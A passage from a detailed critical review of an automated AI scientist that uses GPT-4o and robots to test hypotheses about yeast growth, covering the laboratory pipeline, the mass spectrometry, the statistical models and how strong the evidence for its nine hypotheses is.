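The planner offered possible biological mechanisms in its explanations, but the researchers write that they made too little use of them. Researchers can use a proposed mechanism to choose further experiments. For example, they think that arginine and caffeine probably interact through TORC1, a protein complex that helps control growth in response to nutrients. If so, it would be worth testing whether arginine also changes the effect of rapamycin, another drug that inhibits TORC1. A system that used the planner's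 suggestions could propose such tests itself, but it would need a way to separate sound suggestions from invented ones.

Brunnsåker and colleagues also acknowledge that rule-based agents, meaning ordinary programs with fixed instructions, could have replaced GPT-4o in some steps. That seems right for the experiments in this study, since a template could fill in the eight groups from the hypothesis and the chosen control, and a table of suitable doses could supply the rest. They preferred a language model because such programs take time and expert knowledge to write and test, whereas prompts are quick to change. GPT-4o's advantage here was mostly convenience during development, which would matter more if the system had to handle many different kinds of experiment.

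### Does the logic make the language model more reliable?

Brunnsåker and colleagues call the rules, ontology terms and laboratory limits a logical scaffold for the language model, and their claims about it have changed. In the abstract of the original preprint, *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation*, they wrote that such a scaffold reduces hallucinations, meaning plausible but unfounded statements. In the revised preprint, they instead claimed that it "reduces output incoherence and improves reliability". They repeated this claim in the journal abstract, again without mentioning hallucinations, but in the article itself they still credited the framework with fewer "speculative outputs".

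The researchers designed the system so that GPT-4o doesn't write the hypotheses. They also save every request to GPT-4o and every response in their database, so a reader can trace where an error arose.

The article's main text doesn't include the comparison needed to tell whether the scaffold improves the explanations and plans that GPT-4o writes. Gower's observation about splitting the work between agents concerns a different design choice. Brunnsåker writes in the thesis that the hybrid approach has many advantages over earlier methods such as Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and refine hypotheses, but the article's main text doesn't test the approach against that system either.

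There were also too few experiments to establish reliability. Even if all eight plans that went to the robots were sound, the true failure rate could still be almost a third, because a system that fails 31% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing eight sound plans in a row (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The checks and the human review would also have removed some bad plans before they could be counted.

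The researchers could properly test whether the scaffold improves the plans without using the robots. They could take 100 of their 1,933 hypotheses and have GPT-4o plan an experiment for each, once with the scaffold and once with only a plain-English version of the hypothesis. Yeast biologists could then score the plans without knowing which ones used the scaffold. A simpler first step would be to count how often the checks rejected a JSON file, which the saved responses should make possible.

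Gower argues that hallucinations may not matter much in this setting. If a model invents a fact and builds a hypothesis on it, the experiment will still show whether the hypothesis holds. This is a good argument about hypotheses, since a false one wastes only one experiment. It is weaker for plans, because a badly chosen dose or control can make the result misleading. Brunnsåker warns that language models may misinterpret the context or propose scientifically infeasible experiments, so their output needs careful validation and often human oversight.

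### Where GPT-4o went wrong

The clearest failures that Brunnsåker and colleagues report are reversed effects and misread conditions in hypotheses that combined several stresses. They give no examples or error rates in the main text.

An invented example is the hypothesis that extra glutamate lowers the yeast's resistance to formic acid when the culture also contains a lot of sugar. If the plan had the direction reversed, the prediction would be higher resistance. A plan with the wrong combination might test glutamate with formic acid in some cultures and glutamate with sugar in others, but never all three together. Each half would look reasonable, but the experiment would not test the hypothesis.

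Such hypotheses also require larger experiments. With four nutrient settings and one stressor, either present or absent, there are 4 × 2 = 8 groups. A second stressor doubles this to 16. With ten cultures per group, the number of cultures rises from 80 to 160, and the plan has to describe every group correctly.

The errors cast some doubt on the claim about the scaffold, because they occurred with the scaffold in place. The logic can express a combined hypothesis precisely, but GPT-4o still has to interpret it before planning anything. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest using newer models, or making the agents work directly with the database of hypotheses and facts to constrain their reasoning.

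Newer models may avoid these mistakes without any other changes. GPT-4o is far behind the leading models of late 2026, and even GPT-5 had a much larger role at Ginkgo Bioworks, where it designed the experiments, interpreted the data and proposed new hypotheses. The Chalmers researchers kept their prompts, so they could give a current model the same combined hypotheses and see whether it makes the same mistakes.

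## How do the robots grow the yeast and measure its metabolites?

The JSON file gives the compounds and their doses, but a liquid-handling robot needs a destination and a volume for everything it dispenses. The system therefore passes the experimental variables to PLAID, a program that assigns each culture to one of the small wells arranged in rows on a plastic microwell plate.

A culture's position matters because conditions vary across a plate. Wells near the edge, for example, tend to lose more water to evaporation. If all the caffeine cultures grew there, the effect of evaporation could be mistaken for that of caffeine. A good layout spreads each group across the plate. One example Brunnsåker mentions is the Latin square, in which every treatment appears once in each row and once in each column.

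The system then combines the layout with the protocol and a list of stock solutions to calculate how much of each solution goes where:

stock volume = culture volume × target concentration ÷ stock concentration

A 100-microlitre culture with 5 millimolar arginine would need 100 × 5 ÷ 100 = 5 microlitres of a 100 millimolar stock. A Hamilton Microlab Star, a commercial liquid handler, follows this scheme to fill the plate. The growth medium contains 2% glucose, ammonium sulphate as a nitrogen source, and ampicillin, an antibiotic that kills many bacteria but does not harm yeast. The reference strain lacks the gene *HO*, which matters only for switching between mating types.

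### Twenty hours in Eve

The plate next goes to Eve, a robot scientist once used for drug screening. Eve is a set of instruments and the robotics that move plates between them. A program called Overlord coordinates the instruments, and the system writes the Overlord script from preset values such as the growing time.

A plate reader tracks growth by shining light with a wavelength of 600 nanometres through each well. Cells scatter light, so a denser culture lets less of it through. The reader reports this as optical density:

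OD = log₁₀(I₀ / I)

Here I₀ is the light entering the culture and I is the light leaving it. At an optical density of 1, a tenth of the light gets through. The reading measures cloudiness, not the number of cells, so a stressor that makes cells swell or clump could also affect it.

*Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists* (Bjurström, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes Eve's routine in a separate experiment. Every 20 minutes, the robotics took the plate out of a 30 °C incubator, shook it, lifted the lid to let in air and put the plate in the reader. At the same pace, a 20-hour experiment would produce about 60 readings per culture.

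### Getting the metabolites out

After 20 hours, the robots have to stop the yeast's metabolism quickly. Enzymes can use up some metabolites within seconds, so cells that stayed active during preparation would no longer reflect the conditions in which they grew. Eve passes the plate to another liquid handler, an Agilent Bravo, which mixes each sample with an equal volume of methanol at −80 °C. The cold and the alcohol together stop most of the enzymes' activity. But cold methanol can also make yeast cells leak some of their contents.

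A centrifuge then spins the samples for 10 minutes at 2,240 times the force of gravity. This packs the cells into a pellet, and the liquid above it is discarded. Removing the liquid is especially important here because it contains the supplement. If much of it remained, arginine from the medium would look like arginine from inside the cells.

Brunnsåker and colleagues mention no washing step in the article's main text, so a little medium probably stayed on the cells. It can't have affected the glutamate measurements much, since they did not rise even with 10 millimolar glutamate in the medium. But yeast cells contain so much glutamate that a small residue might not show. Leftover medium is more likely to distort the measurement of a compound that is scarce inside the cells.

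The Hamilton adds 150 microlitres of 80% ethanol, preheated to boiling, and shakes the plate for two minutes on a heater set to 100 °C. The hot ethanol breaks the cells open and dissolves the small molecules. It also destroys the enzymes, which could otherwise become active again as the sample warmed up. Finally, pressure forces the extract through a filter with 0.2-micrometre pores to remove debris that could clog the mass spectrometer.

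### Sorting molecules by shape and mass

Mass spectrometry of metabolites usually starts with liquid chromatography, which separates molecules well but slowly as they travel through a packed column at different speeds. The method that Bjurström and colleagues used takes more than ten minutes per sample. At that pace, the AI scientist's 976 injections would have occupied the instrument for about a week.

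The AI scientist uses an Agilent RapidFire instead, which draws a little extract from each well and sends it through a cartridge to the mass spectrometer. The cartridge briefly holds water-loving molecules such as amino acids. It separates molecules much less thoroughly than a long column does, so the instrument needs another way to tell them apart.

That other way is ion mobility. An electric field pulls the charged molecules, called ions, through a tube of gas. Compact ions slip through quickly, while bulky ones with the same charge hit more gas molecules and arrive later. The speed of an ion is

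v = K × E

where E is the strength of the field and K is the ion's mobility. From the mobility, software can work out the collision cross-section, Ω, which is roughly the area that the ion presents to the gas:

Ω = (3ze / 16N) × √(2π / μkT) × 1/K

In this equation, z is the number of charges on the ion, e the charge of a proton, N the number of gas molecules per unit volume, μ the reduced mass of the ion and a gas molecule, k Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. For ions of similar mass and equal charge, halving the mobility doubles the cross-section.

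The ions next enter the time-of-flight analyser. An electric pulse gives all ions of the same charge the same energy, so heavier ions fly more slowly. Flight time is proportional to √(m/z), where m is the mass and z is the charge number, so an ion four times as heavy as another with the same charge takes twice as long.

The mass measurement has to be precise enough to distinguish glutamine from lysine, both supplements in the study. With one added proton, their mass-to-charge ratios are 147.076 and 147.113, which a time-of-flight analyser can tell apart. Leucine and isoleucine contain the same atoms in a different arrangement and so have the same mass, which means the analyser can't separate them. Ion mobility can distinguish many such pairs by shape, but these two are so similar in shape that they remain difficult to separate.

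The software identifies a metabolite by comparing its mass-to-charge ratio and collision cross-section with those in a library. Brunnsåker and colleagues built the library from the metabolites in the Yeast9 model and took the cross-sections from a public database, AllCCS. Where AllCCS had no measured value for a common ion of an amino acid, they used a predicted one, which makes those identifications somewhat less certain.

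### What AutonoMS adds

The RapidFire and the mass spectrometer are controlled from two separate computers, with software made for human operators. AutonoMS, a program from the same research group, does the operator's job, partly by imitating mouse clicks and menu choices, because the instruments offered no direct way for another program to control them (Reder, Bjurström and colleagues, 2024, *AutonoMS*). An update that rearranged the menus could presumably break this.

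AutonoMS starts from a table of samples and settings. It runs the injections, splits the data into one file per well, and calibrates the cross-sections against ions with known values. It then passes the files to Skyline, an open-source program that finds the peak for each metabolite and measures its area. A larger peak area means more of the metabolite.

Reder and colleagues first tested the system on pure chemicals. For five of them, including arginine and histidine, the signal rose in line with the concentration over a thousandfold range. They then filled a plate with identical samples of yeast extract, so any variation had to come from the dispensing or the instrument. They ran 368 injections in 38 minutes, once for positive ions and once for negative ones. Strong signals stayed fairly steady, but signals with a peak area below about 10,000 varied a lot.

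The yeast extract produced 812 distinct signals, but one metabolite can produce several signals, and many signals have no known identity. The final panel had 35 known yeast metabolites that gave a strong enough signal and had published cross-sections.

AutonoMS was also faster than Agilent's own workflow, finishing the test with pure chemicals in 25 minutes instead of an hour. Reder and colleagues call this about a quarter of the time, although it is closer to two-fifths.

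These tests showed that the instrument could run unattended and give consistent readings for the more abundant metabolites. People had grown the yeast in flasks and done nearly all the extraction by hand, so the tests did not cover those steps. The AI scientist's robots now do both tasks for the experimental samples, though people still move some plates between machines. The 2024 tests also bypassed the RapidFire's cartridges, so the instrument could make an injection about every five seconds. The AI scientist's runs used a cartridge and were probably slower.

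### Catching bad measurements

A mass spectrometer's sensitivity can drift during a run, for example as residue builds up inside it. If all the untreated samples went first and all the caffeine samples last, this drift would look like an effect of caffeine. The system therefore injects the samples in random order.

The system also injects quality-control samples throughout the run. These all come from a reference extract of unstressed yeast, so a change in their readings suggests a change in the instrument. Between blocks of samples, the system injects blanks of pure extraction solvent to detect background signals and residue from earlier samples.

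People grow and extract the quality-control samples by hand, in a separate batch, so these samples can show that the mass spectrometer drifted but not that a robot extracted one row of the plate badly. The roughly ten replicates in each group protect better against such extraction errors.

After the run, a program discards any injection in which the RapidFire's sensors detected too little sample. It also removes any metabolite whose average signal is weaker than in the blanks, or that is missing from more than a third of the samples. If a metabolite appears as several kinds of ion, the program keeps only the kind that varied least in the quality-control samples.

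Next comes normalisation, which corrects for differences in the total amount of material. This is essential because stressed cultures contain fewer cells. The program divides each metabolite's signal by its value in the quality-control samples, finds the median of these ratios and divides the whole sample by that median. In this invented example, the culture has grown half as densely as the reference:

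| Metabolite | Reference signal | Sample signal | Ratio | Normalised signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alanine | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Leucine | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Lysine | 60 | 30 | 0.5 | 60 |
| Proline | 20 | 12 | 0.6 | 24 |
| Arginine | 80 | 120 | 1.5 | 240 |

The median ratio is 0.5, so the program doubles every signal. Alanine, leucine and lysine then match the reference, and arginine is three times as high as the reference, up from one and a half times in the raw data.

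The normalisation method assumes that most metabolites stay at their usual level in each cell, which may not hold under a severe stressor. If formic acid halved most of the measured metabolites in every cell, normalisation would hide the drop and make the unaffected metabolites appear to double.

The program then estimates the missing values from the other measurements, so up to a third of the values for a metabolite can be estimates. This does little harm if the gaps are random, but a metabolite may be missing from one group because those cells contain almost none of it. An estimate based on other samples could then be too high. Finally, the program flags as outliers any samples whose overall profile is far from the rest.

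The growth data go through similar checks. The program subtracts the average of the three nearest blank wells from each curve, which also corrects for some differences across the plate. It excludes and reports any culture whose total growth, final density or curve shape is too unusual. The cut-off is three median absolute deviations. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the values from their median. A single extreme culture barely affects this measure, but could inflate a standard deviation enough to go undetected.

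### How many cultures were there?

The study comprised 976 injections, of which 336 were quality-control samples. The other 640 were experimental samples, one for each culture. Brunnsåker and colleagues report 52 conditions, made up from 21 nutrient compositions and 8 treatments.

The researchers write that each plate allowed up to ten replicates per condition, and elsewhere that each condition had at least ten. These statements seem to conflict, but both can be true if the first refers to a single plate and the second to the whole study, because some conditions occurred on several plates.

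The totals support this reading. Eight of the nine hypotheses needed a new experiment, and each experiment had its own plate. The three experiments in Brunnsåker's thesis had eight groups each. If the other five did too, ten replicates per group would give 8 × 8 × 10 = 640 cultures, which matches the reported number.

The number of conditions also fits. Four groups on each of the eight plates received the stressor, which makes 32 groups. Formic acid without a supplement appeared on two plates, so the 32 groups covered 31 different conditions. Adding the 21 nutrient compositions without a stressor gives 52. Most conditions had ten replicates, but the baseline with neither stressor nor supplement would have been on all eight plates and so had 80. Some analyses may have used fewer replicates after outliers were removed.

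The ten cultures in each group shared a plate, the same stock solutions and the same 20 hours. A mistake in preparing the caffeine stock, for example, would have affected every caffeine culture equally. The totals are too small to include a second plate for any hypothesis, so the replicates show how consistent the results were within one run, but not whether another run would give similar results.

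The AI scientist obtained a metabolite profile from every culture, which is still an achievement. In their own study, Bjurström and colleagues had to pool 96 cultures of 80 microlitres to get enough cells for one metabolite sample. The AI scientist's medium contained 16 times as much glucose, which supports many more cells. Brunnsåker and colleagues have made about 24 gigabytes of data public, so other researchers can repeat the processing from the raw instrument files.

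### What the measurements miss

Many metabolites go undetected because they are too scarce or don't take on a charge easily. Molecules also compete for charge, so an abundant compound can weaken the signal of a rarer one. Chromatography reduces this problem by spreading the molecules out in time, but the AI scientist's faster method loses some of that protection.

The gaps can be large. Bjurström and colleagues looked for 85 metabolites related to respiration, identified 14 and kept 9 after quality control. Many of their targets were acids that their mass spectrometer detects poorly. The AI scientist uses a different instrument and may do better, especially with amino acids. But Brunnsåker warns that a researcher who doesn't see a pathway's metabolites could wrongly conclude that the pathway is inactive. The gaps also limit the search for new hypotheses, since the system can't propose a metabolite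 that it didn't detect.

The measurements give only relative amounts of each detected metabolite. A normalised peak area can show that one group contains twice as much arginine as another, but not how many millimoles are in the cells. Peak areas of different metabolites can't be compared either, because some molecules take on a charge more easily than others.

The timing of the sample causes another problem. Yeast first ferments glucose into ethanol and later switches to consuming the ethanol, which changes its metabolism considerably. After 20 hours, an untreated culture may have switched while a stressed one has not. Some differences between their metabolites would then reflect the stage of growth rather than a direct effect of the stressor. Bjurström and colleagues could not rule out a difference in growth stage in their own experiment, even though they compared strains in the same medium.

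The test for whether a supplement builds up in the cells avoids most of this problem because it compares only cultures without the stressor. But it can't show whether the supplement also builds up in stressed cells, which are the ones the hypothesis is about. For instance, a stressor that damages the cell membrane might change how much of an amino acid enters the cell.

A single sample shows how much of a metabolite the cells contain but not its flux. To measure flux, researchers usually feed cells a nutrient that contains a heavy form of carbon and track how quickly that carbon spreads through the metabolites. This would require more samples and a mass spectrometry method that can track the heavy carbon.

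## How does it decide whether a result supports a hypothesis?

At the end of an experiment, the system has a growth curve and a metabolite profile for each culture. A program analyses both and produces a short statistical summary. Brunnsåker and colleagues rely on these statistics to determine whether a hypothesis is true.

### From a growth curve to a single number

The program first looks for outliers. One of its measures is total variation, the sum of all the rises and falls between successive readings. A curve that climbs smoothly from 0.1 to 1.1 has a total variation of 1.0. If an air bubble raises a single reading by 0.5, the total roughly doubles.

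The cut-off of three median absolute deviations may be stricter than it sounds. If values follow a bell curve, it equals about two standard deviations, so the program would discard about 4% of sound cultures on each measure, or about three cultures on a plate of 80. Statisticians often multiply the median absolute deviation by 1.48 to avoid discarding so many, but this step doesn't appear in the article's main text. Discarding sound cultures makes the data look more consistent, and the results more certain, than they are.

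After subtracting the background, the program smooths each curve by fitting it piece by piece to neighbouring readings. It then calculates the AUC with the trapezoidal rule, which joins successive readings with straight lines and adds up the area beneath them:

AUC = Σ (ODᵢ + ODᵢ₊₁)/2 × (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ)

ODᵢ is the optical density at time tᵢ. Readings of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 at 20-minute intervals would give (0.15 + 0.30) × ⅓ = 0.15 density-hours.

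A single number loses some information. A culture that starts late and then grows fast can have the same AUC as one that starts early and grows slowly. A biologist might suspect different causes, but the analysis treats the two cultures as equal.

### The growth model

The program fits a generalised linear model to the logarithm of the AUC. In its standard form, this is ordinary linear regression. Brunnsåker and colleagues describe the terms in words, and a chart in Brunnsåker's thesis shows that the stressor has a separate interaction with the negative control. Written out, the model is

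log(AUC) = β₀ + β₁T + β₂D + β₃(T × D) + β₄N + β₅(T × N) + ε

For the caffeine experiment, T is 1 if the culture contains caffeine and 0 if it doesn't, D is the dose of arginine in millimolar, and N is 1 if the culture contains alanine, the negative control. The last term, ε, is the variation that the model doesn't explain.

The hypothesis depends mainly on β₃, the interaction between caffeine and arginine. If β₃ is zero, arginine has the same proportional effect on growth with caffeine as without it. A negative value means arginine reduces growth more, or increases it less, when caffeine is present. The coefficient β₅ measures the same interaction for alanine.

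Because the model uses logarithms, its effects multiply. If a stressor leaves 50% of normal growth and a supplement leaves 90%, the model expects 45% from the two together, and any departure from 45% counts as an interaction. A coefficient β converts to a percentage change as follows:

change = 100 × (e^β − 1)

The model also assumes that each extra millimolar of supplement changes growth by the same percentage. It could miss a supplement that helps growth at 5 millimolar and harms it at 10, because the best straight line through such results could be almost flat.

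### Resampling the cultures

The usual formulas for the uncertainty of a regression assume that all groups vary by about the same amount. Stressed cultures may vary more than healthy ones, so the researchers use a bootstrap instead. The program draws cultures at random from the experiment, putting each one back after drawing it, until it has drawn as many as the experiment had. Some cultures therefore appear several times and, on a plate of 80, about 37% don't appear at all. The program then fits the model to this sample and records the coefficients.

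It does this 5,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting values for a coefficient form its confidence interval. If an interval lies entirely below zero, the effect is negative and statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The program also calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least as large as the one observed. The main text gives no formula, but a common method is to double the share of resamples in which the coefficient has the opposite sign. With 5,000 resamples, a p-value below 0.001 would then mean that at most two had the opposite sign.

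Bootstrap intervals tend to be slightly too narrow when each group has only about ten cultures, and they reflect only the variation within a single plate.

### Arginine and caffeine

The system predicted that extra arginine would make yeast less resistant to caffeine. Brunnsåker and colleagues report these effects on the AUC:

| Effect | Change in AUC | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 millimolar caffeine alone | −53.4% | < 0.001 |
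| Arginine alone, per millimolar | −2.5% | < 0.05 |
| Interaction of caffeine and arginine, per millimolar | −19.0% | < 0.001 |
| Interaction of caffeine and 5 millimolar alanine | −31.6% | < 0.01 |

The arginine figures are per millimolar, so at the higher dose they apply five times over. The following calculation from the reported coefficients sets the growth of untreated yeast at 100:

| Culture | Calculation | Expected AUC |
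|---|---|---|
| Arginine alone | 100 × 0.975⁵ | 88 |
| Caffeine alone | 100 × 0.466 | 47 |
| Both, without an interaction | 100 × 0.466 × 0.975⁵ | 41 |
| Both, with the interaction | 100 × 0.466 × 0.975⁵ × 0.81⁵ | 14 |

Arginine alone reduces growth by about 12%, but it reduces the growth of caffeine-treated yeast by about 69%, from 47 to 14. This interaction is large even if the effects are added rather than multiplied, because subtracting the two separate losses from 100 gives an expected value of about 35, still far above 14.

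The test is also stricter than Gower's most concrete version of the hypothesis, which a fall from 47 to 41 would have satisfied.

The 19% per millimolar figure comes almost entirely from the higher dose, because the lower dose was close to zero. The model implies that 1 millimolar arginine would leave caffeine-treated yeast at about 37, but nobody tested that dose.

### Is the effect specific to arginine?

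Alanine also made caffeine more harmful. Its interaction was −31.6%, compared with about −65% for the same dose of arginine (0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35). On the log scale the model uses, alanine's interaction is a little over a third as large as arginine's.

Brunnsåker and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to arginine because alanine, the negative control, had a smaller effect. This standard is looser than their own definition of a hypothesis, which says a negative control should not produce the predicted outcome at all, as alanine did. A fairer reading is that extra amino acids may make caffeine somewhat more harmful in general, and that arginine does so more strongly than alanine.

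Specificity depends on the difference between the arginine and alanine interactions, but the main text gives a p-value only for each interaction separately. The program could calculate a p-value for the difference from the existing resamples by subtracting alanine's interaction from arginine's in each one.

The arginine cultures also received four times as much extra nitrogen as the alanine cultures, because the doses were equal but an arginine molecule contains four nitrogen atoms and an alanine molecule only one. This probably matters little, since the medium already contains plenty of nitrogen, but a control matched for nitrogen would show whether it does.

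If the interaction works through the protein complex TORC1, as the researchers suggest, its direction is puzzling. Earlier studies tie arginine closely to TORC1 activity, but amino acids generally activate the complex, whereas caffeine inhibits it, so extra arginine might be expected to counteract caffeine. The experiment did not measure TORC1 activity, and other explanations are possible, such as arginine causing more caffeine to build up in the cells.

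### Did the arginine build up in the cells?

The hypothesis is about arginine inside the cells, so the program also compares the arginine signal between groups of cultures without caffeine. It uses the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the measurements from two groups together and adds up the ranks in each group. If the supplement has no effect, high and low ranks should be mixed fairly evenly between the groups.

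Suppose each group has ten cultures, and every culture with arginine has a stronger signal than every culture without it. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 ranks into two groups of ten, and only one puts the ten highest in the arginine group, so this result would be very unlikely by chance. Because the test uses only the order of the values, one extreme measurement can't dominate the result. But the test doesn't show how much more arginine the cells contained.

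Arginine rose significantly at the higher dose. The thesis chart marks the p-value as below 0.01 but not below 0.001, so the groups probably overlapped a little, unless quality control had removed several samples.

As Gower describes these hypotheses, if the first state occurs, the second follows at some later time. The experiment can't confirm that order because it measures arginine only once, after 20 hours of growth. Samples from the first few hours would show whether arginine builds up before growth slows.

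For each hypothesis, the article's summary table records whether the supplement accumulated, whether resistance changed in the predicted direction, and whether the effect was specific. The arginine–caffeine hypothesis passed all three tests. The main text includes no formal rule for combining these results into a verdict, and no statement of whether a program or a person made the final judgement on specificity.

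### How distinct were the metabolite profiles?

The last check tests whether the groups differ in their overall metabolism. The program uses partial least-squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), which finds the weighted combinations of metabolite signals that best separate groups known in advance. It uses five combinations and treats each of the eight groups in an experiment as a separate class. The researchers then test how well the method assigns a culture to its group from the metabolite profile alone.

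They measure this with the F1 score, which for each group is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the cultures assigned to a group that belong to it. Recall is the share of the group's cultures that the method finds. If the method assigns eight cultures to a group of ten and six of them belong there, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.67. The macro F1 score is the average of the F1 scores for all groups, and 1 is a perfect score.

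Brunnsåker and colleagues write that PLS-DA showed "clear separation" and that cross-validation "indicated high model reliability", but the scores in Brunnsåker's 2025 thesis are more modest. The thesis shows three experiments (arginine with caffeine, glutamate with spermine, and glutamate with formic acid), with cross-validated scores of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.62. Scores in the journal version may differ slightly if the researchers repeated the analysis.

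Random guessing among eight equal groups would score about 0.125, so the profiles clearly contain information about the treatments. Whether they show an effect of the supplement is less certain. The scores below are calculations for a method that recognises some differences perfectly and guesses at random among the groups it can't tell apart:

| What the method can recognise | Approximate macro F1 |
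|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.125 |
| Only whether the stressor is present | 0.25 |
| The stressor and the negative control, but not the supplement | 0.50 |
| Everything except the difference between no supplement and the lower dose | 0.75 |
| Everything | 1 |

A score of about 0.5 is therefore possible even if the supplement has no detectable effect on the cells' metabolism. At least one of the two glutamate experiments scored 0.50 or less, and glutamate did not measurably accumulate in either. The real errors may follow a different pattern, and a table of which groups the method confused with which would show whether they do.

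"High reliability" is therefore too strong a description of these scores. The charts of separated groups are also weak evidence, because PLS-DA is given each culture's group label and uses it to find differences. With many metabolites and few samples, it can separate the groups even when the data are random. The cross-validated scores are a better guide. The growth results come from a separate analysis, so this weakness does not affect them.

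### When growth is close to zero

Interactions are hardest to interpret when cultures barely grow. Suppose a stressor alone lowers the AUC from 100 to 10 and a supplement alone lowers it to 40. Under the model, the expected AUC for the two together is 100 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 4. But the cells the robot put in at the start scatter some light even if they never divide. If this keeps the AUC from falling below 8, the measured value is twice the expected one, which the model treats as a 100% positive interaction. The supplement would appear to protect the yeast from the stressor only because the AUC could not fall any further.

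Small errors also matter more when the AUC is near zero. An error of 2 units in the background changes an AUC of 100 by 2%, but an AUC of 8 by 25%. If the corrected AUC is zero or negative, it has no logarithm, and the program must either drop the culture or adjust the value. Dropping the cultures that grew least would make the stressor look milder than it is.

This problem can't explain the interaction between arginine and caffeine. Together they did more harm than expected, whereas a floor on the measurements would make two harmful substances appear to protect against each other. If anything, a floor would have hidden part of the effect. The problem is a greater concern for aminoadipate and formic acid, because each is highly toxic to the yeast on its own, and Brunnsåker and colleagues warn that saturation may have affected the result for that pair.

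### Many tests at once

When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level still gives a significant result one time in twenty on average. The growth model has five effects, so eight experiments produce 40 p-values, not counting the tests for accumulation. The main text doesn't describe a correction for running this many tests.

The most important tests are those of the eight interactions between a stressor and a supplement. If none of these interactions were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The chance of at least one false result in the predicted direction is lower, about 18%, because half of the false results would point the other way. But the researchers also present some interactions in the unexpected direction as potentially interesting findings, so the 34% figure is the relevant one for the study as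 a whole.

The simplest remedy for multiple testing is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The threshold becomes 0.00625 for eight interactions and 0.00125 for all 40 effects. The interaction between arginine and caffeine meets both thresholds, since its p-value is below 0.001. The one between aminoadipate and formic acid, reported only as p < 0.05, probably meets neither.

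## What did it find, and how strong is the evidence?

The system tested nine hypotheses, eight with new experiments and one with data it already had. Three of the predictions about growth were correct, three were the opposite of what happened, and three were followed by no clear effect. Each prediction in the table describes what adding the supplement should do to resistance, so the table reverses the hypotheses about caffeine, acetic acid and lithium.

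| No. | Supplement and stressor | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance | Did the supplement accumulate? | Specific effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arginine, caffeine | lower | lower | yes | yes |
| 2 | Glutamate, spermine | lower | lower | no clear rise | yes |
| 3 | Glutamate, formic acid | lower | higher | no clear rise | no |
| 4 | Glutamine, acetic acid | higher | lower | no clear rise | no |
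| 5 | Lysine, concentrated sucrose | lower | higher | yes | yes |
| 6 | Arginine, lithium | higher | no clear change | yes | no |
| 7 | Proline, lactic acid | higher | no clear change | yes | no |
| 8 | Aminoadipate, formic acid | higher | higher | no, it fell | yes |
| 9 | Proline, formic acid | lower | no clear change | no clear rise | no |

These entries follow Brunnsåker and colleagues' summary table, with two corrections. For glutamate and formic acid, their table shows a predicted increase and an observed decrease, but the hypothesis predicts a decrease and the text reports an increase, so the table probably has the two signs swapped. The table also shows a rise in glutamine, but according to the text, including the discussion, glutamine did not accumulate significantly. Neither correction changes the number of successful predictions.

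For hypotheses 1, 2 and 8, the growth prediction held and the effect was specific. Of these, only hypothesis 1 also passed the third test, which was whether the supplement accumulated as intended. But its effect counts as specific only under the researchers' loose standard, because the alanine control also made caffeine more harmful. If a control must not produce the predicted effect at all, none of the nine hypotheses passes all three tests.

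Six of the eight new experiments found a statistically significant interaction between the supplement and the stressor. The predicted direction was correct in three of those six, as many as random guessing would get right on average. Excluding aminoadipate, which didn't come from the yeast databases, it was correct in two of five. A method that predicted the direction correctly 70% of the time would get two or fewer of five right about one time in six, so the rules may still have some predictive value, but these results provide no evidence of it.

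### Glutamate and spermine

Yeast makes a small molecule called spermine, but too much of it is toxic. The system predicted that extra glutamate would make yeast less resistant to spermine. Glutamate alone raised growth slightly, but chance could explain the increase. In cultures with 1 millimolar spermine, the interaction between the two lowered growth by 4.6% for each millimolar of glutamate (p < 0.01). At 10 millimolar glutamate, this compounds to a reduction of about 38% (1 − 0.954¹⁰).

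Alanine, by contrast, raised resistance to spermine by 45.5% at 10 millimolar (p < 0.05), so a general effect of extra amino acids can't explain why glutamate was harmful. The glutamate result is therefore the most clearly specific of the three successes in the table, although the glutamate level inside the cells did not rise.

Brunnsåker and colleagues suspect that the cells turned the glutamate into another metabolite, which then affected resistance. This is plausible because yeast uses glutamate to make many other compounds, but they did not identify the metabolite. They also point out that several reactions connect glutamate and spermine in the metabolism of glutathione, a compound that helps protect cells from chemical damage. This shared pathway suggests where to look for a mechanism, but it doesn't explain why more glutamate would make spermine more toxic.

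The abstract of the original preprint, *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation*, called these effects "antagonistic", which normally means that two substances weaken each other's effect. In the revised preprint, Brunnsåker and colleagues described "synergistic growth inhibition", which means the opposite. The published numbers fit the later wording better, though "sensitisation" would be more exact, since glutamate did not inhibit growth by itself.

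### Two similar acids, two different results

The system also predicted that glutamate would lower resistance to formic acid, but the interaction raised growth by 9.5% per millimolar (p < 0.001), or about 148% at 10 millimolar. The negative control, which the article names as alanine, raised growth by 486% at the same dose (p < 0.001). According to Brunnsåker and colleagues, this nearly cancelled the effect of the acid.

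Extra glutamine was predicted to help with acetic acid, but the interaction between the two lowered growth by 4.3% per millimolar (p < 0.05), or about 36% at 10 millimolar. Leucine, the control, lowered growth by 36.9% (p < 0.01), so the effect wasn't specific to glutamine.

Formic and acetic acid are both weak acids that harm yeast in similar ways, so it is odd that amino acids protected yeast against one but made the other more harmful. Different amino acids may have different effects. Acidity could also explain the formic acid results, and this would be easy to check.

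A weak acid enters yeast cells mainly in its uncharged form. The share of the acid in this form is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(pH − pKa))

where pKa is a constant for each acid, about 3.75 for formic acid. At pH 4, around 36% of formic acid is uncharged, compared with only 5% at pH 5. A supplement that raised the pH by one unit would therefore remove most of the harmful form before it reached the cells.

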